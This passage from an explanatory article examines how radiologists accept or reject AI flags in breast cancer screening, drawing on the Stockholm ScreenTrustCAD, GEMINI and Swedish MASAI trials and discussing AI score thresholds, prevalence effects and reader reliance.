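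Individual thresholds make sense in principle because the best setting depends on how well the reader can reject false marks. In the invented screening example, finding one more cancer is worth 30 false recalls. A reader who accepts 5% of false flags should use the lower threshold, which adds about 21 false recalls per additional cancer. For a reader who accepts 10%, it adds about 41, so the higher threshold is better. But readers don't know their own acceptance rates, and in the Collab-CXR experiments experience did not predict who benefited from AI. The hospital would have to measure each reader's decisions before it could recommend a setting.

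Readers might also learn what a score means by adjusting the threshold themselves. If they lower it, the new marks show them what kinds of finding lie just below the usual cutoff. One of the Kenyan radiologists wanted to experiment in this way, to see how often the AI missed or over-called disease. In daily work, readers would notice many of the false marks but few of the misses. They could see both by practising on old cases with known outcomes, without any risk to patients, though nobody seems to have tested this.

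Letting readers choose the threshold during real work is dangerous mainly because of the same gap in feedback. Suppose a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year moves from the lower to the higher threshold in the example. About 500 flags disappear, of which one or two are cancers. The radiologist notices every day that there are fewer flags to check, but will probably never learn about the cancers. Readers who set the threshold from their own experience are therefore likely to raise it over time, even where a lower one would serve patients better. Consistent with this, one user in the sleep study preferred adding missed arousals by hand to deleting so many false ones. That is reasonable when the user will search the whole recording anyway, but a radiologist cannot add a cancer that nobody has noticed.

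Hiding marks does less harm if the reader would have rejected them anyway. A radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark might pay more attention to a few high-scoring ones. The extra attention would help only if some of the remaining marks were true ones that the radiologist would otherwise have rejected. The Osaka results are too imprecise to show whether it helped.

Individual settings would also make readers less consistent. Two radiologists could see different marks on the same image, and a supervisor might not know that a resident had seen fewer. The significance of a missing mark would also depend on the setting. In the Munich data, an inpatient without an effusion alert had a 19% chance of an effusion at one setting and 8% at the other, so a reader who switched between them would need to remember which was active.

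Letting readers choose among a few thresholds that the hospital has tested on its own patients would avoid the worst of these problems. The software could display the active setting beside the image and store it with the report, so that the hospital could later check how readers performed at each one. Even a large service would need several years of data to tell whether readers missed more unmarked cancers at one setting than at another, because 25 unmarked cancers a year would give it only about eight for each of three settings.

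## AI flags and radiologists' flags in Swedish breast screening

ScreenTrustCAD, a large trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, collected enough cases between April 2021 and June 2022 to study how radiologists respond to an AI's flags. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, the examination goes to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists, not always the same two, decide whether to recall the woman. For the trial, the hospital added Lunit's AI program as a third independent reader, and a flag from any of the three led to a discussion.

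Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported that one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers among 55,581 women, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more examinations than the two radiologists, but their flags led to 4% fewer recalls because the discussants dismissed so many of the AI's flags.

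### What the discussants accepted

A second analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), compares the flags that the discussants accepted. Of the 54,991 women it covers, the three readers flagged 5,489 for discussion, and the discussants recalled 1,348, although the recalls in the table add up to 1,353. The 590 women missing from this analysis included 34 with cancer, so they were probably women who had reported a lump.

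| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value of recall | False recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 3.5 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 28 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 39 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 3 |
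| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 1.9 |

The discussants recalled women about three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, but the women recalled after an AI flag were over six times as likely to have cancer. Part of this difference in cancer rates arises because the discussants were stricter with AI flags. If they accept only the most convincing ones, a larger share of the women they recall will have cancer, even if the AI's flags are no better than the radiologists'.

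Counting cancers per flag instead of per recall removes most of this effect. The AI's 1,886 lone flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses (1.0%), and the radiologists' 1,858 led to nine (0.5%). A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 11. But the AI's count is more likely than the radiologists' to be too low, because fewer of the women it flagged had the further tests that reveal a cancer.

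The rest of the difference depends more on whether the AI also flagged the examination than on who flagged it. Among women recalled after both radiologists flagged the examination, 34.2% had cancer if the AI had flagged it too, but only 2.5% did if it had not. When a lone radiologist flagged an examination, the AI had not flagged it either. The low predictive values in the table therefore show that this program rarely failed to flag a cancer that a radiologist could see, not that radiologists are poor readers. A missing AI flag was thus strong evidence against cancer.

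### Under-reliance or sensible filtering

According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower's team thinks the results suggest that discussants relied less on the AI than on a fellow radiologist. But the team also acknowledges that discussants may have recalled fewer of the women flagged only by the AI because the signs were less obvious to a radiologist, not because they distrusted the AI. An accompanying editorial, Grimm (2025), has a firmer title, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

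Whether the discussants relied too little on the AI depends on how likely cancer was in the women they only just decided not to recall. The 22% average chance of cancer among women recalled after a lone AI flag does not measure this. If the AI had flagged 86 suspicious lesions and 1,800 plainly harmless shadows, recalling only the 86 women with suspicious lesions (4.6%) would have been right. If finding one cancer is worth 30 false recalls, as in the earlier invented example, recalling all the other 1,800 women would have been worthwhile only if at least 59 of them had cancer. If fewer did, recalling some of them could still have been worthwhile.

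A low predictive value is more informative than a high one. If discussants recall the most suspicious cases first, the last woman they recall has at most the average chance of cancer among those recalled. They recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and 18 of these women (2.9%) had cancer. For someone who would accept at most 30 false recalls per cancer found, a recall is worth making only if the chance of cancer is at least 3.2%, so some of these recalls were not worth making. Someone who would accept 50 might well approve of all of them. The trial is therefore better evidence that discussants gave too little weight to the absence of an AI flag than that they wrongly dismissed the AI's flags. In the Nottingham experiment, missing marks seemed to influence readers too much, but the Stockholm radiologists had flagged these women before anyone saw the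 AI's output.

The AI's threshold also affects the comparison. Before the trial, the team set it at a score of 53.4, at which one radiologist and the AI would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists in a set of older mammograms. At that threshold, the AI flagged 5.5% of the examinations in the 2025 analysis, while the average radiologist flagged 4.3%. The threshold therefore partly explains the low recall rate for AI flags, because the extra flags are mostly false. But flags with low scores can also be useful. AuntMinnie shows the mammogram of a 49-year-old woman with a 6 mm invasive tumour that only the AI flagged, with a score of 54.

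The discussants could see the AI's score for every examination and an outline of each finding. They also knew when two radiologists had already found nothing, and Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this knowledge made them less inclined to recall the woman. Two negative readings are evidence against cancer, but a lone radiologist's flag also comes with two negative readings, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI. Treating the two situations so differently makes sense only if the AI's negative reading is weaker evidence than a radiologist's, and the table suggests the opposite. The discussants may have had another reason, because the radiologist who had raised the flag was sometimes in the room and could explain the concern, whereas the AI gave only an outline and a score.

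### Cancers that appeared later

The best test would count the cancers that later appeared among the women whom the discussants did not recall. Dembrower's team planned a 23-month follow-up for this purpose but does not appear to have published the results. The British arbitration study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women for 39 months, but it tested a different program (Google's) on past mammograms, so its readers' decisions affected no patients.

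With the AI as second reader, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. It lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%, counting every cancer found up to and including the next screening round. The arbitrators spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but did not recall about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. If finding one cancer justifies up to 30 false recalls, the benefit and harm of arbitration were nearly equal. The true balance is probably more favorable to arbitration, because further tests would not have revealed every cancer that appeared up to three years later.

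The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 of the women with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screening round, and that round found the other 52. Experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these 84, the AI had marked only other places, so rejecting its marks was reasonable. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest cases of arbitrators rejecting a correct flag. The arbitrators had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, and in about two thirds of those cases they said the earlier images had changed their decision. Some cancers grow slowly, so a lesion that has hardly changed in three years can look harmless and still be cancer.

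Another trial suggests that readers are right to dismiss most lone AI flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which senior readers reviewed 1,345 additional examinations that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women (4.1%), 11 of whom had cancer (20%), almost the same proportions as for lone AI flags in Stockholm. Of the women the centre recalled routinely, 21.9% had cancer, so the readers do not seem to have held the AI's flags to a much higher standard. They dismissed over half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms. A stricter threshold would have removed 449 flags, which had led to ten recalls and the detection of one cancer.

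However, some experimental evidence suggests that readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a radiologist's. The French study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* randomized whether the first opinion came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. The second readers dismissed only 13 of 316 correct positive opinions, but the researchers attribute 13 dismissals to the AI's opinions, so apparently none of the radiologists' were dismissed. They also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether the AI or a radiologist had made them (19.1%, compared with 13.6%). Hiding the source would therefore be a doubtful remedy for under-reliance.

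These studies suggest that most of the discussants' rejections were sensible, but that they also dismissed some cancers the AI had correctly marked. The number of cancers dismissed this way in Stockholm is unknown.

### How prevalence and threshold shift decisions together

The Stockholm discussants worked in ordinary screening, and the team had chosen the AI's threshold for that setting. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested the same program, also with a threshold chosen for ordinary screening, with readers who saw far more cancers. Three radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, by double reading and consensus discussion, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers used a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had chosen to match the specificity of the average screening radiologist.

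| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, after consensus | 61% | 98% |
| Test set without AI, after consensus | 81% | 67% |
| Test set with AI, after consensus | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists' results moved roughly halfway towards the AI's own. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women. The AI led radiologists in the two reading positions to change 66 and 102 readings from positive to negative, but only two and four from negative to positive. Between 31% and 38% of the changes to negative were wrong. The radiologists most often dropped findings that they had already considered doubtful.

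Under the recall rule, radiologists should recall more readily when cancer is more common. At a threshold of 30 false recalls per cancer and a prevalence of 0.5%, recall is justified if the image shows something at least about 6.6 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women. In the test set, recall is justified unless the image shows something at least 30 times as common among healthy women as among women with cancer. The radiologists did not know the proportion of cancers in the test set, but they probably noticed that it was high and became readier to recall, which was a change in the right direction.

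The AI's threshold stayed the same whatever the prevalence of cancer, but a mammogram it left unflagged was more likely to be from a woman with cancer when prevalence was higher. In the test set, the AI left 482 mammograms unflagged, and 118 of these (24%) were from women with cancer. At the same sensitivity and specificity, about one in 600 unflagged women in ordinary screening would have cancer. A radiologist who trusts a negative result equally in both settings will over-rely on it in the test set.

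The value of the change in the radiologists' decisions depends on prevalence too. In the test set, they cleared about three more healthy women for each additional cancer missed, a very poor exchange at 30 false recalls per cancer. In a screening population with a prevalence of 0.5%, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would spare about 600 false recalls per missed cancer. (Readers in screening could not actually gain that much, since their specificity is already about 98%.)

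The AI made the radiologists stricter and probably also helped them tell women with cancer from healthy women. A standard model assumes that radiologists' suspicion follows two equally wide bell curves, one for each group. In that model, greater strictness alone would have raised specificity to only about 74% as sensitivity fell to 75%, but the radiologists reached 86%. Some of the change may be due to practice, because the session with AI always came second. Prevalence is also not the only reason for the difference from the original screening, whose readers had earlier images and knew about any symptoms.

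The researchers distinguish this kind of shift from over-reliance that increases errors of every sort, and they suggest that a hospital could use the shift deliberately. Radiologists should recall more readily when they know that a list contains many cancers, and less readily when they know that it contains very few.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this idea in southern Sweden by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, write that they meant to take advantage of the bias the AI introduces. They expected readers who knew a woman's risk score to make fewer false recalls in low-risk cases and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

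In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region. Readers saw the risk score from the start but saw the marks only after a first look. Marks appeared only for scores of 8 to 10, which limited false marks to the roughly 30% of examinations with the highest scores. The software also labelled about the top 1% as extra high risk, and the researchers told readers to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

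| AI score | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 (1.2%) | 36 | 8% |
| 10, but not extra high | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| Extra high | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

Readers recalled far more women when the score was high, as the researchers had intended. But although they were instructed to recall women in the extra-high group, they cleared 301 of the 490. Perhaps most of the AI's errors there were easy to recognise, or perhaps readers trusted their own judgment more than the instruction. If finding one cancer justifies 30 false recalls, clearing all 301 women was right only if fewer than ten of them had cancer.

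The first results covered about 80,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the later results, from all 105,934 women in the trial. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
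|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, first 80,000 women | 244 | 203 |
| False recalls, first 80,000 women | 617 (1.5%) | 614 (1.5%) |
| Readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, full trial | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity, full trial | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity, full trial | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The early increase in detected cancers was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports a later figure of 29% more cancers, again without more false positives. This is much better than older CAD did in American practice, and the comparison was with two readers rather than one.

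The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer of stage T2 or above (38, compared with 48), but they present these counts only as description. Sensitivity rose even in women with extremely dense breasts, from 60% to 71.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

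The rise in sensitivity came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. The published rates imply about 6.4 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared within two years. Many would probably have been found at a later screening instead. Others might never have caused harm, a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. In the first 80,000 women, readers found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. Later screening rounds should show how much the women gain from the earlier diagnoses.

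### Why MASAI does not measure calibrated reliance

MASAI is strong evidence that this whole arrangement works at least as well as double reading, with much less work. But the AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, readers knew the risk scores, some images had marks, and readers had an instruction about the highest scores. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The results do not show how much each of these contributed.

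Readers could behave very differently and still produce the same totals. Radiologists who accepted nearly every true mark and few false ones would find more cancers, but so might radiologists who rejected many true marks, if the scores directed their attention to the right women. The score-10 group made up only 7% of examinations but contained 208 of the 244 cancers, so even imperfect readers would benefit from examining those images more closely. Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. That rate gives little information about cancers that readers missed because the score was low or no mark appeared. It could also stay the same if more false recalls among high-risk women offset fewer among low-risk women.

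To measure reliance, the researchers would need each reader's decision before and after the marks appeared, and the outcomes of women who had marks but no recall. Even then, the AI would have influenced the first decision, because readers already knew the risk score. Separating the effects of the marks, the scores and the assignment of readers would take additional trial groups, such as one in which readers saw marks but no scores, and another in which the AI assigned examinations to one or two readers without showing them anything. Each group would have to be very large because cancers are rare.

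MASAI also used a single reading centre, one program and one make of machine, and its radiologists were mostly very experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once readers learn that such a system is safe. In Britain, the EDITH trial of AI-assisted mammogram reading is under way. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the tool would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. British women normally wait three years between screenings, compared with one and a half to two in Sweden, so a cancer that a reader wrongly dismisses in Britain has longer to grow before the next mammogram.
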